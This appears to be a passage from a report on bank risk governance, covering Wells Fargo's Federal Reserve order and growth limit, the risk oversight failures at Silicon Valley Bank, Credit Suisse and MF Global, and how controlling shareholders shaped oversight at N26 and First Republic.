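The Federal Reserve agreed that serious problems had not reached the board properly, but it did not excuse the directors. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced letters telling every current director that the board had not met supervisors' expectations. Separate letters criticized Stumpf and Sanger for their own performance. The bank agreed to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. The order itself did not require these replacements, according to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the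 Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*.

Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), which every director had to sign, cited the risk-management section of Regulation YY. It gave the bank 60 days to submit two plans, one for the board and one for managing compliance and operational risk (the risk of losses from failed procedures, systems or staff conduct). The board's plan had to cover:

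- how directors would hold senior managers accountable
- how they would get enough information to judge the risk staff's work
- how pay would reflect broken rules and bad risk outcomes
- how the staff overseeing compliance and operational risk would be independent of the businesses and report separately to the CRO and to the board or one of its committees

Requiring separate reporting lines would have made it harder for someone in Russ Anderson's position to control what the CRO and directors learned.

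From the second quarter of 2018, the limit required the bank to keep its average total assets over any two consecutive quarters at or below its total at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could continue to take deposits and make loans, but once it reached the ceiling it had to shrink one business to expand another. Because the limit applied to an average, the bank could go slightly over the ceiling in one quarter if it stayed below it in the next.

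To have the limit lifted, the bank had to get its plans approved, carry them out and pass a review by outside experts, which the order required by September 30, 2018. A second outside review would later check whether the improvements worked and would last.

Wells Fargo took much longer. Elizabeth Duke, who had signed the order as chair of the bank's board, resigned in March 2020, days after a House committee's staff criticized the bank's slow progress. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on June 3, 2025, but left the rest of the order in force (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the order on March 5, 2026, after the bank had completed both outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026).

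### Penalties for executives and risk staff

The board took more than $180 million in pay from senior managers, according to Wells Fargo (2017). The OCC later penalized several of them.

| Person | Role | Action by the bank | Later penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | Lost about $69 million in pay | $17.5 million and a lifetime ban from banking (2020) |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the retail bank | Lost about $66 million in pay | $17 million, a ban from banking, and three years' probation for obstructing a bank examination (2023) |
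| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | Lost his 2016 bonus and part of a share award | $1.25 million (2020) |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Retail bank's risk officer | Dismissed in February 2017 | $10 million and a ban from banking (2025) |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | Lost his 2016 bonus and part of a share award | $7 million (2025) |

In January 2025, the OCC also ordered Paul McLinko, a senior auditor, to pay $1.5 million. Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko could ask a federal appeals court to overturn their orders, so they may not have to pay those amounts.

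Few people in control jobs have faced penalties this large. Loughlin's penalty is the most instructive for other CROs, because he had raised concerns about sales pressure as early as 2012 and Tolstedt had resisted him. His case gives them a strong reason to take a disagreement to the board instead of trying to persuade the head of the business. But the penalties came too late to influence anyone during the scandal. The OCC's order against Russ Anderson came almost eight years after the bank dismissed her.

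### What the growth limit cost

In *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve*, Wieczner (2018) called the limit a severe handicap in a competitive industry. Wells Fargo had slightly fewer assets at the end of 2024 than at the end of 2017, while JPMorgan Chase's assets had grown by more than half.

The limit may have cost Wells Fargo about $24 billion in profit over seven years. This rough estimate assumes that the bank would otherwise have grown by 4 percent a year and earned a typical profit of 1 percent of assets. After seven years, it would have had about $2.6 trillion of assets, $0.6 trillion more than the limit allowed, and would have earned about $6 billion more in the seventh year alone. The estimate would be far higher if the bank had grown at JPMorgan's rate.

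The loss to shareholders was probably smaller than such figures suggest. Without the limit, they would have had to leave more capital in the bank to support its growth, and some of the extra loans would have gone bad. The limit also pushed managers to drop their least profitable business first. Still, investors valued the limit's removal. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reported that the bank's shares surged on the news.

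The limit also did some harm to customers. In April 2020, while the government was distributing emergency loans to small businesses through banks, Wells Fargo said the limit left it room for only about $10 billion of them. Within days the Federal Reserve excluded those loans from the limit, on condition that the bank give up its earnings from them. The exception prevented much of the harm in this case, but the episode shows that a limit on a whole bank restricts useful lending along with the rest of its business.

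The limit arguably lasted too long. Tolstedt and Stumpf had left before it began, so the cost fell on shareholders, some of whom had bought their shares after the scandal. Lifting it also depended on what the Federal Reserve found "acceptable" or satisfactory, which made it hard for investors to predict when it would end. But the bank's problems went well beyond the false accounts. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. That order makes it hard to argue that the bank was ready to grow by then, though it is weaker evidence about the two and a half years that followed.

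### What made the bank change

Wells Fargo had scrapped its sales targets more than a year before the growth limit, so the limit was not what ended the false accounts. Outside pressure did more to bring about the change than the risk committee did. Regional managers had objected to the targets for years and had won little more than extra training and a modest cut in the 2013 targets. Managers reported the sales pressure to the board as a major risk only after the Los Angeles Times exposed it in late 2013, and reports of misconduct then began to fall.

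The City Attorney's lawsuit in May 2015 prompted the bank to examine whether customers had lost money. The bank's settlement with the regulators on September 8, 2016, made the scale of the problem public. Five days later the bank announced that it would end its sales targets, and Stumpf resigned the following month.

The directors deserve some credit for Tolstedt's departure, which they and the new chief operating officer, Tim Sloan, had agreed on before the settlement. But she left more than a year after the lawsuit, while the bank was negotiating with regulators. The case is therefore weak evidence that a risk committee and a CRO can restrain a successful executive without outside help.

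The growth limit mattered more for the slower work of rebuilding the bank's controls. The bank had begun this work before 2018, and moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central risk staff in 2016. But despite federal orders that year, it had not fixed all the weaknesses that supervisors had identified. The $185 million settlement equaled about three days of the bank's 2016 profit, so directors who cared only about shareholders had little financial reason to hurry. The limit gave them a reason, because the bank now lost a chance to grow in every further quarter that its controls stayed weak.

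Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's former vice chair for supervision, credited the improvement to "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision," according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). No similar bank went through the same scandal without a growth limit, so we can't tell how much each of the three contributed. The limit probably kept the work on the board's agenda through two changes of chief executive, but the work was still slow.

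## Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse and MF Global

Silicon Valley Bank and the broker MF Global both collapsed after their risk oversight failed, whereas Wells Fargo's false accounts never threatened its survival. Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for most of 2022. MF Global's CRO objected to the chief executive's plans and lost his job. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a single client after its risk staff saw the danger but deferred to the business side.

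### Silicon Valley Bank: a missing officer and a broken limit

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, mostly because customers deposited money they had raised. Many of these deposits were far above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

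On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it was selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, according to *Key Takeaways*, the summary of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. California's bank regulator closed SVB that day.

The Federal Reserve review's chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that supervisors and the bank both concluded in early 2022 that the CRO, Laura Izurieta, lacked the experience to manage risk at such a large bank. The chief executive said in February that he would replace her. She stopped doing the job in April and left the company in October, and the post stayed vacant until Kim Olson took over in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023).

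A committee of senior risk officers ran the department in the meantime, but many of them were new. Supervisors could have cited SVB for breaking the CRO requirement in Regulation YY, but decided against it because the bank was actively looking for a suitable CRO.

| 2022 | Risk function and board | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Chief executive plans to replace the CRO | Began removing hedges against rising interest rates |
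| April | CRO stops doing the job | Changed an assumption about deposits, which lowered reported interest-rate risk |
| July | Post vacant | Removed the remaining hedges |
| October | Post vacant | Changed assumptions in the liquidity stress test, which lowered the cash it required |
| November | Board receives its first substantive report on the year's deposit losses | Proposed larger changes to the bank's funding and investments |
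| December | New CRO starts | |

SVB therefore made some of its worst decisions of the year while the post was vacant. But the vacancy cannot explain the most basic failure, because SVB was already breaking its own limit on interest-rate risk when Izurieta left.

That limit applied to the "economic value of equity", an estimate of what a bank's assets are worth today minus what its debts are worth. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of deposits. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose 4 percent of their value, or $4 billion. A deposit that pays little interest becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, provided the customer leaves it there. If the bank assumes that customers will stay for about two years, the value of what it owes falls by about $1.8 billion. Its equity falls from $8 billion to $5.8 billion, a drop of 27 percent.

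Suppose the bank now assumes that customers will stay for three years. The value of what it owes falls by about $2.8 billion, and equity drops by only 16 percent. That is within the 20 percent limit, so the bank is no longer in breach, even though it hasn't sold any bonds.

SVB made this kind of change in April 2022, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The reviewers found little support for the new assumption because many of the deposits were recent and rates were rising quickly. The change helped only temporarily, as rates kept rising and customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest. An internal chart shows SVB over its limits for most of September 2020 to October 2022.

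The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did. The board's statement of risk appetite did not include this measure. It covered only how a gradual fall in interest rates of one percentage point would affect income over the next year. SVB's directors had therefore adopted a risk appetite that did not address the danger that eventually caused the bank to fail.

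The review does not record what the committee's members did with the reports. They may have accepted managers' assurances that higher rates would increase profits, which the bank's income model predicted until late 2022. The bank remained over a limit for years with the committee's knowledge. The quarterly reports that Regulation YY requires would hardly have helped a committee that already had the information.

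Other checks were also weak. The group meant to challenge the bank's treasury staff worked more as their collaborator. Internal auditors had reported problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. Investors could not apply pressure either. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the three banks that failed that spring had told investors they had limits for interest-rate or liquidity risk but had not disclosed when they exceeded them.

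### What supervisors knew about SVB

Examiners saw in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that SVB had broken the limit, but they rated its management satisfactory through 2021, partly because the bank was making good profits. In May 2022 a more experienced team issued three urgent findings, on the board, the risk function and internal audit, and in August it lowered the governance score to Deficient-1. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors look at future risks as well as current financial results.

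Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, thought the 2023 review inadequate and commissioned a new one from a consulting firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as rushed, narrow and done by the agency's own staff. Bowman announced Starling's first findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, but that some thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It was also unclear who had the authority to decide.

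Starling's interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed support the 2023 criticism of SVB's risk staff. McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* quotes one supervisor as saying the bank had "inadequate talent or expertise" in the departments that checked its businesses. Another recalled perhaps one person there checking the risks from outside suppliers.

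Bowman said in an October 14 speech that SVB received 54 formal findings from 2019 until it failed, and that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to the Ritz Herald. The bank still had 31 open findings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks (Washington Examiner, *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*, 2023).

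Bowman's claim seems to conflict with the earlier review, unless she meant it narrowly. In November 2021 supervisors sent SVB six findings about liquidity. They criticized its stress test for unsuitable assumptions about deposits, and its emergency funding plan for relying on money it might not be able to raise. In November 2022 they issued a finding that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. In these findings, supervisors told the bank to measure and plan for its risks better, but they did not tell it to hold more cash or reduce its exposure to rising rates.

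SVB built a better stress test in response to the liquidity findings. By the end of August 2022, the test showed that the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Managers called this an "operational" shortfall. In October they changed two assumptions, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to examine them in 2023.

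This history only partly supports Bowman's reforms, which direct examiners away from procedures and towards material financial risks. A procedural finding revealed SVB's shortage of cash six months before the run. Supervisors then failed to make the bank act on it, which fits her complaint about slow decisions better than her complaint about procedural findings.

The two reviews differ on why supervisors were slow. The 2023 reviewers partly blamed the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and a policy of being less assertive with banks. Bowman said the new review found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from her predecessor Randal Quarles had caused the delays. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already questioned Starling's connection to Quarles, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of rewriting history.

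According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), Starling's preliminary report mainly assesses three earlier government reviews. It is therefore too early to treat it as settling the dispute. The 2023 reviewers were also in an awkward position because they were judging their own employer. But both reviews found that supervisors had the important information many months before the bank failed.

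### Credit Suisse: limits that the business could outgrow

Credit Suisse had a CRO and a board risk committee when the investment firm Archegos defaulted in March 2021. Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, whose earlier hedge fund had pleaded guilty to fraud in 2012. Archegos used contracts called swaps to bet on the shares of a few companies. Credit Suisse bought the shares as a hedge and passed their gains and losses on to Archegos, so Archegos had to put up only a fraction of their value as security.

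That fraction, called the margin, determines how much of a loss the client can cover. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut it to about 7.5 percent on new swaps, enough to cover a $750 million fall on $10 billion of shares. If the shares fell by $3 billion and the client could not pay, the bank would lose the other $2.25 billion. The margin was also fixed when each trade began, so Archegos did not have to post more as its positions grew larger and riskier.

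The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a special committee of the bank's board and published its report that July. The lawyers found no fraud by employees and concluded that the bank's systems had generally shown the danger. Archegos had a limit of $20 million on "potential exposure", an estimate of what the bank might lose if the client defaulted. By August 2020 the estimate was above $500 million.

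Two groups of risk staff saw these numbers. One worked inside the business that served hedge funds, and its head had previously been a salesman responsible for the Archegos relationship. The other, the credit risk department, was independent of the business. An analyst there repeatedly raised the breaches, but the department let the business work out a solution with Archegos. When Archegos also broke a limit based on a hypothetical market crash, the business moved some of Archegos's trades to another legal entity of the bank where that limit did not apply.

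In September 2020 a Credit Suisse committee of senior business and risk managers asked for better margin terms from Archegos. It did not discuss Archegos again until March 8, 2021, when the bank's positions for Archegos exceeded $20 billion. The business had proposed a margin that would rise with risk, but Archegos kept postponing talks about it, and the committee gave the business more time. Between March 11 and 19, Credit Suisse paid Archegos about $2.4 billion because the shares in its positions had risen. The bank could have tried to withhold that money while it negotiated.

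A limit can restrain people only if breaking it has a consequence. At Credit Suisse, a breach of Archegos's limits led to a discussion with the business, whose managers did not want to lose the client to a rival. Their caution about upsetting Archegos is odd, because the bank earned only $17.5 million from it in 2020. The bank eventually lost about 300 times that amount on the client.

The lawyers found that the most senior executives learned of the size of the problem only in the week of March 22, days before the default. They describe no earlier warning about Archegos to the board's risk committee. The CRO, Lara Warner, had access to the directors, but she could not report the danger to them because her staff had not told her about it. She left in April 2021, and the risk committee's chair, Andreas Gottschling, withdrew his candidacy for re-election to the board that month.

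This makes the case weak evidence about whether the committee was willing to act, because it had little chance to do so. It could still have asked for a list of the largest and longest breaches of client limits. It had enough reason to ask, because Credit Suisse had lost about $214 million the year before when another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted.

### MF Global: an objection that reached the board

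MF Global was a futures broker, so the bank rules would not have covered it. Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, became its chief executive in March 2010 and set out to turn it into an investment bank. To raise profits, he had the firm buy bonds issued by Italy, Spain and other European governments that investors had begun to worry about.

The firm financed the bonds with loans that ran until the bonds matured, using the bonds as security. The bonds paid more interest than the loans cost, and accounting rules let MF Global record the expected profit at once. If none of the governments defaulted, the trade would make money. But if the bonds lost value before they matured, the lenders could demand more cash, and a small broker might run out.

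Michael Roseman, the CRO, testified about this to a subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee in February 2012. He had told Corzine of his concerns as the position grew during 2010. That autumn Corzine wanted to raise the limit to $4.75 billion, and Roseman showed the directors scenarios for how much cash and capital the firm might need. By his account, others challenged the scenarios as implausible, and the board approved the higher limit in November.

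The company told Roseman in January 2011 that it was replacing him, and he left in March. His successor, Michael Stockman, reported to the chief operating officer instead of the chief executive. Stockman told the subcommittee that he at first considered the positions acceptable but became worried as Europe's debt crisis deepened that summer. The directors approved further increases, and by the autumn the firm held about $6.3 billion of the bonds, several times its equity. Lenders and customers lost confidence in October, and MF Global filed for bankruptcy on October 31. About $1.6 billion of customers' money was missing, though they eventually got it back.

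Corzine was right that the bonds would be repaid. Roseman was right that the firm might not have the cash to wait.

The subcommittee's report of November 2012 put most of the blame on Corzine and described an atmosphere in which nobody could challenge his decisions. The evidence does not prove that MF Global removed Roseman for objecting, since the firm was moving into new businesses and could reasonably have wanted a CRO with other experience. Still, an employee who saw him object in November and lose his job in January would probably have concluded that objecting could put their own job at risk.

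The directors' role is more troubling for supporters of the bank rules, because the directors heard from the CRO in person and had the power to refuse. Corzine had far more trading experience than most of them, and the dispute concerned a scenario that had not happened. A Republican-led subcommittee investigating a prominent Democrat wrote the House report, but Roseman's account of the November meeting does not depend on the subcommittee's judgments.

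### Vacancy, deference and removal

These failures call for different remedies. SVB needed a deadline for filling the CRO's post and a deputy with enough authority to object in the meantime. It also needed a rule against changing a model to cure a breach unless someone outside the treasury approved it. It may be fair to the bank for supervisors to excuse a vacancy while it searches, but SVB kept making large decisions during its search.

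At Credit Suisse, the most useful change would have been an automatic consequence for exceeding risk limits. For example, the business could have been barred from adding trades for a client that had been over a limit for ten days, unless the CRO personally approved an exception. The CRO would then have heard about Archegos in 2020. Requiring quarterly board reports does much less when staff several levels down decide what is important enough to include.

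The OCC's heightened standards and the Basel principles both call for the board to approve a CRO's dismissal. That requirement might not have kept Roseman in his job, because MF Global's directors had just rejected his advice. Supervisors could have helped more if the firm had been required to tell them why it was changing its CRO, since they would at least have learned of the disagreement ten months before the bankruptcy.

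The cases also differ in who received the warning. At Credit Suisse it did not reach the CRO, and at SVB it reached the risk committee but apparently not the full board. MF Global's directors heard the warning and approved the trade anyway. More reporting lines would have helped most at Credit Suisse and least at MF Global.

### Failures leave better records than successes

Investigators wrote about these firms because the firms had lost a great deal of money, so the reports are a poor guide to how often risk committees and officers work. Suppose that four of 200 banks fail and that two of the four had no CRO for part of the previous year. If 98 of the other 196 banks also had a vacancy, then banks with a vacancy failed no more often than the rest, but nobody could tell that from reports on the four failures alone.

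Hindsight adds to the problem. A large bank's risk staff may send hundreds of warnings in a year, and investigators pick out the one that came true. The directors who ignored it look careless, although they may have been right to ignore most of the others.

The Archegos default allows an unusual comparison because several banks had the same client. Nomura lost almost $3 billion and Morgan Stanley about $900 million, while Goldman Sachs called its losses immaterial and Deutsche Bank reported none. The banks that lost least sold their shares sooner, and some had demanded more collateral. No law firm published a long report on what Deutsche Bank's risk staff did, so it is hard to know whether they overruled anyone or the bank simply sold faster.

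The best documented success was at Goldman Sachs. Its details are public largely because investigators suspected the firm of wrongdoing. According to Joe Nocera's 2009 article in the New York Times Magazine, the firm's mortgage business had small losses on ten trading days in a row in December 2006. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, who also oversaw the risk staff, called a meeting of traders, risk managers and the controllers who checked the traders' prices. They decided to reduce the firm's exposure to subprime mortgages.

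E-mails that a Senate subcommittee published in 2010 and 2011 confirm this instruction. Viniar wrote that one position was "just too big" and that the firm might have to spend money to shrink it. The mortgage traders sold securities and bought protection against defaults, and within about two months had switched from betting on the subprime market to betting against it. Goldman's mortgage business made money in 2007, while Merrill Lynch and Citigroup lost billions.

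Unlike most of the other evidence, this case shows executives changing a particular plan after the people responsible for risk objected to it. But it gives little support to the structure that Congress later required, because executives made the decision rather than a board committee, and Viniar held two jobs that the Basel principles say should be separate. He had the authority to make traders sell, and he had daily prices that he trusted. The Senior Supervisors Group had also found that authority and honest valuation mattered more than formal independence.

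A risk function can protect its own firm while leaving the losses with others. Goldman reduced its risk partly by selling mortgage securities to clients, some of whom lost heavily, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle fraud charges over one such deal. It still needed government support in the autumn of 2008.

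## Banks controlled by founders or large shareholders

Directors have less freedom when one shareholder controls the bank. A shareholder with more than half the votes can normally elect the whole board. At most Delaware companies, that shareholder can also remove directors without giving a reason, often by written consent instead of waiting for the annual meeting. By contrast, MF Global's directors could have refused to let Jon Corzine buy more European bonds, and he did not own enough shares to replace them.

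A founder may not need to own half of a bank's shares to control it. Suppose a bank has 100 million shares, and the founder's 10 million carry 20 votes each while the other 90 million carry one. The founder then has 69 percent of the votes but bears only a tenth of any loss in the shares' value. Even without special shares, an owner of 30 percent can often win board elections because many small shareholders don't vote.

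A controlling shareholder rarely has to dismiss directors, because those who want to keep their seats know they must please the shareholder. Requiring the board to approve a CRO's dismissal therefore gives the CRO little protection when the shareholder wants the CRO gone. The board also chooses the members of the risk committee, so it can replace a committee chair who resists the shareholder without removing her as a director.

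The committee can still make a dangerous plan more awkward to carry out. Directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, and minority shareholders can sue over a breach. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, the company generally has to disclose this within four business days. Examiners can also read the committee's objections in its minutes. But each of these matters only if a court, an investor or a supervisor acts on it.

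### Controlled companies and the independent chair

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq treat a listed company as "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than 50 percent of the votes for directors. A controlled company may operate without a majority of independent directors and without independent pay and nominating committees if it discloses this. It still needs an independent audit committee because federal securities rules require one.

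Controlled companies must also still have the independent risk committee chair that Regulation YY requires. The clause on the chair in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) makes no exception for them. It uses the exchanges' definition of an independent director, but the exchanges' exemption for controlled companies removes only their quotas for independent directors. Unlisted bank holding companies, including those with a single owner, need an independent chair too. When the Federal Reserve first proposed the rule, it called the active involvement of independent directors "vital to robust oversight of risk management", according to Mondaq's *The Fed Inserts Itself into Corporate Governance Above State Corporate Law*.

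The American tests of independence mainly concern ties to the company and its managers, so the requirement protects the committee less than it seems to. Both exchanges say that owning a lot of stock does not by itself prevent a director from being independent. A majority owner who has no job at the bank and takes no fees from it might therefore be able to chair the risk committee himself, or give the post to an old friend. European guidelines are stricter and normally do not count a controlling shareholder, or anyone who represents one, as independent.

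### Whether large owners want more risk

A controlling shareholder harms risk oversight more if he wants the bank to take large risks than if he is cautious. A powerful owner is usually expected to increase risk because he can make hired managers accept risks that they would otherwise avoid to protect their careers.

*Bank governance, regulation and risk taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) tested this on some of the largest listed banks in 48 countries. Its main measure of safety, the z-score, adds a bank's return on assets to its equity as a share of assets and divides the sum by the standard deviation of its return on assets. A bank with a return of 1 percent, equity of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points scores 6, meaning its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the bank would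 score 3.

Banks with more powerful shareholders took more risk. The effect of regulation also depended on who owned the bank. Deposit insurance was associated with more risk where a large owner had the power to exploit it. Stricter capital rules were associated with less risk at banks with scattered shareholders, but could be associated with more risk at banks with a dominant shareholder. One explanation is that owners who must put more of their own money into a bank look for riskier loans to restore their return. The earlier example, in which more equity made shareholders prefer the safe plan, does not allow for this because its choice of plans was fixed.

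A comparison across countries cannot fully separate owners' effect on a bank's risk-taking from their choice of which banks to own. An investor who likes risk may buy a large stake in a bank that already takes it. Still, the finding gives supervisors a reason to consider who owns a bank before assuming that a rule will work there as it does elsewhere.

Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990), in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, reached a similar conclusion for the United States. They compared 38 large, listed bank holding companies by the combined stake of their managers and directors, and measured risk from share prices. Banks where this stake was large, which they called stockholder-controlled, took significantly more risk between 1979 and 1982, a period of relative deregulation. The term can be misleading, because a large combined stake makes managers think more like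 shareholders but does not mean that any one of them could replace the board.

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, found the link only at banks with low "franchise value", the future profits a bank can expect to earn if it survives. They estimated this value for 367 American bank holding companies from 1991 to 1995. In the earlier example, the risky plan was worth 14 to shareholders on average and the safe one 11. If survival is worth another 10 in future profits and the bad outcome closes the bank, the safe plan is worth 21 and the risky one 19, so shareholders prefer the safe plan, as cautious managers do.

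Among banks with low franchise value, those whose managers and directors owned no shares took less risk. Where these insiders did own shares, the size of their stake made no difference to risk. This is evidence against the idea that risk keeps rising as a founder's stake grows, though the data mostly describe ordinary listed banks and cover calm years. Banks with low franchise value also took more risk when shareholders owning at least 5 percent each, whether insiders or not, together held more of the shares.

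### The cautious owner

A large owner can also be the most careful person in the bank. Suppose one person owns all the equity in the earlier example and has no other wealth. The safe plan leaves her with 11, and the risky plan gives her an even chance of 28 or nothing. Most people would take the 11, even though the gamble pays 14 on average. If she had another 50 invested elsewhere, she would be choosing between 61 for certain and an even chance of 78 or 50, and the gamble would look much better. The founder with special voting shares and a tenth of the equity may be closer to the second case.

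Evidence from small American banks gives some support for this. Of 270 state-chartered banks in the central United States in the early 1990s, 110 were run by a member of the group that owned the largest stake. These managers had on average 86 percent of their personal wealth in the bank, compared with 21 percent for hired managers. Banks with hired managers were less risky when a major owner who monitored the manager also had much of his or her wealth in the bank. Such an owner has a reason to check the loans and the power to dismiss the manager, while a director with a few thousand shares may have neither.

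BOK Financial in Oklahoma shows that this can happen at a larger bank. The investor George Kaiser bought its main bank from the government in 1991 and kept a majority of the shares for decades. In 2008 BOK was among the larger American banks that declined the government's offer of capital. One bank is weak evidence, and Kaiser's other investments made him less dependent on BOK than a small-town banker would be on his own bank.

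Regulation seems to affect which kind of owner a bank gets. Cebenoyan, Cooperman and Register, in *Deregulation, Reregulation, Equity Ownership, and S&L Risk-Taking*, argue that managers with large stakes in savings institutions weigh the gains from risk that deposit insurance allows against the consequences regulators impose. They found evidence that the link between ownership and risk depends on the regulatory regime. A bank with a powerful owner may therefore respond more strongly than others to both lax and strict supervision.

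### N26

N26, a German bank that customers use through a phone app, had repeated trouble with its supervisor while its founders ran it. Valentin Stalf and Maximilian Tayenthal founded it in Berlin in 2013 and were joint chief executives. Investors valued it at $9 billion in 2021. By 2025 the founders together owned only about 20 percent of the shares, so despite their influence they could still lose a dispute with other investors.

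BaFin, the German financial supervisor, first acted against N26 over weak controls on money laundering. In May 2021 it ordered the bank to improve its computer monitoring and customer checks, and to find enough staff for both. It also appointed a special commissioner to monitor the work (BaFin, *N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021). In November it limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month. It also capped the bank's mortgage-backed exposures at €500 million in all countries, and said it might adjust the limits as the bank made progress (BaFin, 2021). BaFin raised the monthly customer limit to 60,000 in 2023 and lifted it in 2024.

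The limit slowed N26's growth but did not stop it. The bank had 3.7 million revenue-generating customers in 2021 (Banking Dive, 2025) and 5.6 million by the end of 2025. It also spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025). Yet an audit that BaFin commissioned in 2024, the year it lifted the limit, found that the bank was still not properly organized, with serious weaknesses now in risk management, complaint handling and the organization of lending. The limit may have helped with the earlier problem, but it did not give N26 a risk function that could keep up with new business.

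In March 2025, BaFin fined N26 €15,000 over a more basic lapse in board oversight. The supervisory board had not approved a loan to a member of the bank's own management or supervisory board within the required four months, according to DAS INVESTMENT's *Finanzvorstand Arnd Schwierholz verlässt N26* (2026). The fine was small, but loans to insiders are the kind of transaction that a board is supposed to check when managers have a lot of influence.

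After the new audit, investors moved to oust the founders. BaFin had also indicated that it would formally warn two members of the management board, according to Finextra's *N26 bids to quell investor unrest with appointment of ex-central banker*. Under German banking law, BaFin usually has to give such a warning before it can demand a manager's removal for breaking the rules. Stalf stepped down that September. He was originally due to join the supervisory board, where he would have overseen his successors. Andreas Dombret, a former central banker nominated by the founders and several investors, became the supervisory board's chair.

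| Change at N26 | Who brought it about |
|---|---|
| Limit on new customers, 2021–2024 | BaFin |
| Stalf's exit, September 2025 | Investors, after BaFin's audit |
| Cap on marketing spending, 2025 | BaFin |
| Extra capital, a ban on new Dutch mortgages and another monitor, December 2025 | BaFin |
| Tayenthal's exit, December 2025 | Tayenthal himself, after pressure from investors |
| Outside chief executive, April 2026 | The new supervisory board |

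Tayenthal left four months earlier than planned, about two weeks after BaFin's December order. dpa's *N26-Mitbegründer zieht sich aus operativem Geschäft zurück* credits the supervisory board under Dombret with quickly settling the bank's leadership by hiring Mike Dargan from UBS. news.at's *N26-CEO Valentin Stalf zieht sich aus operativer Führung zurück* had reported in August that a new chief risk officer, Jochen Klöpper, was due to start that December. The board made important changes, but only after BaFin had documented the problems and most of the owners had turned against the founders. If the founders had held 60 percent of the votes, the investors could not have forced them out, and BaFin would have had to remove them itself or keep tightening its restrictions.

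The founders have left their posts but still own shares. The finance chief then left in August 2026, and his successor's appointment in October filled the last vacancy on the management board, according to Hübner's *N26 holt Branchenveteran Heß als Finanzvorstand* (2026). According to dpa-AFX's *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026), Dargan wants to at least double the number of customers by 2030 and declined to say whether BaFin had relaxed the cap on marketing.

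### First Republic

A founder can also dominate a bank with very few votes. Jim Herbert started First Republic in San Francisco in 1985, ran it for more than three decades and became executive chairman in 2022. By then he owned only a small part of it. His authority came from a long record of growth and very few bad loans, which gave directors little reason to doubt the strategy of making large, cheap mortgages to wealthy customers.

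That strategy depended on low interest rates and on loyal depositors, many of whom had far more in their accounts than the insurance limit. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, customers withdrew about $100 billion from First Republic. Regulators closed the bank on May 1 and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. In its review that September, the FDIC blamed the bank's rapid growth, its reliance on uninsured deposits and its managers' failure to reduce interest-rate risk enough. The agency's inspector general added that examiners had missed chances to act earlier.

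Neither First Republic's board nor its supervisor changed the bank's strategy in time. The bank had more than $200 billion in assets, but Regulation YY did not apply to it because it had no holding company. Rules on controlling shareholders would not have covered its founder, because his stake was too small.

### What supervisors can do about a controlling owner

Supervisors have the most power over a founder before they license the founder's bank. Revolut, a British payments company led by its founder and largest shareholder, Nik Storonsky, applied for a UK banking licence in early 2021. The regulators granted one only in July 2024, with restrictions. According to press reports, the Bank of England had wanted Revolut to replace its six classes of shares with one, and the company agreed terms with its investor SoftBank to do so. Because Revolut needed the licence, the regulators could press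 for this change without proving misconduct or removing anyone.

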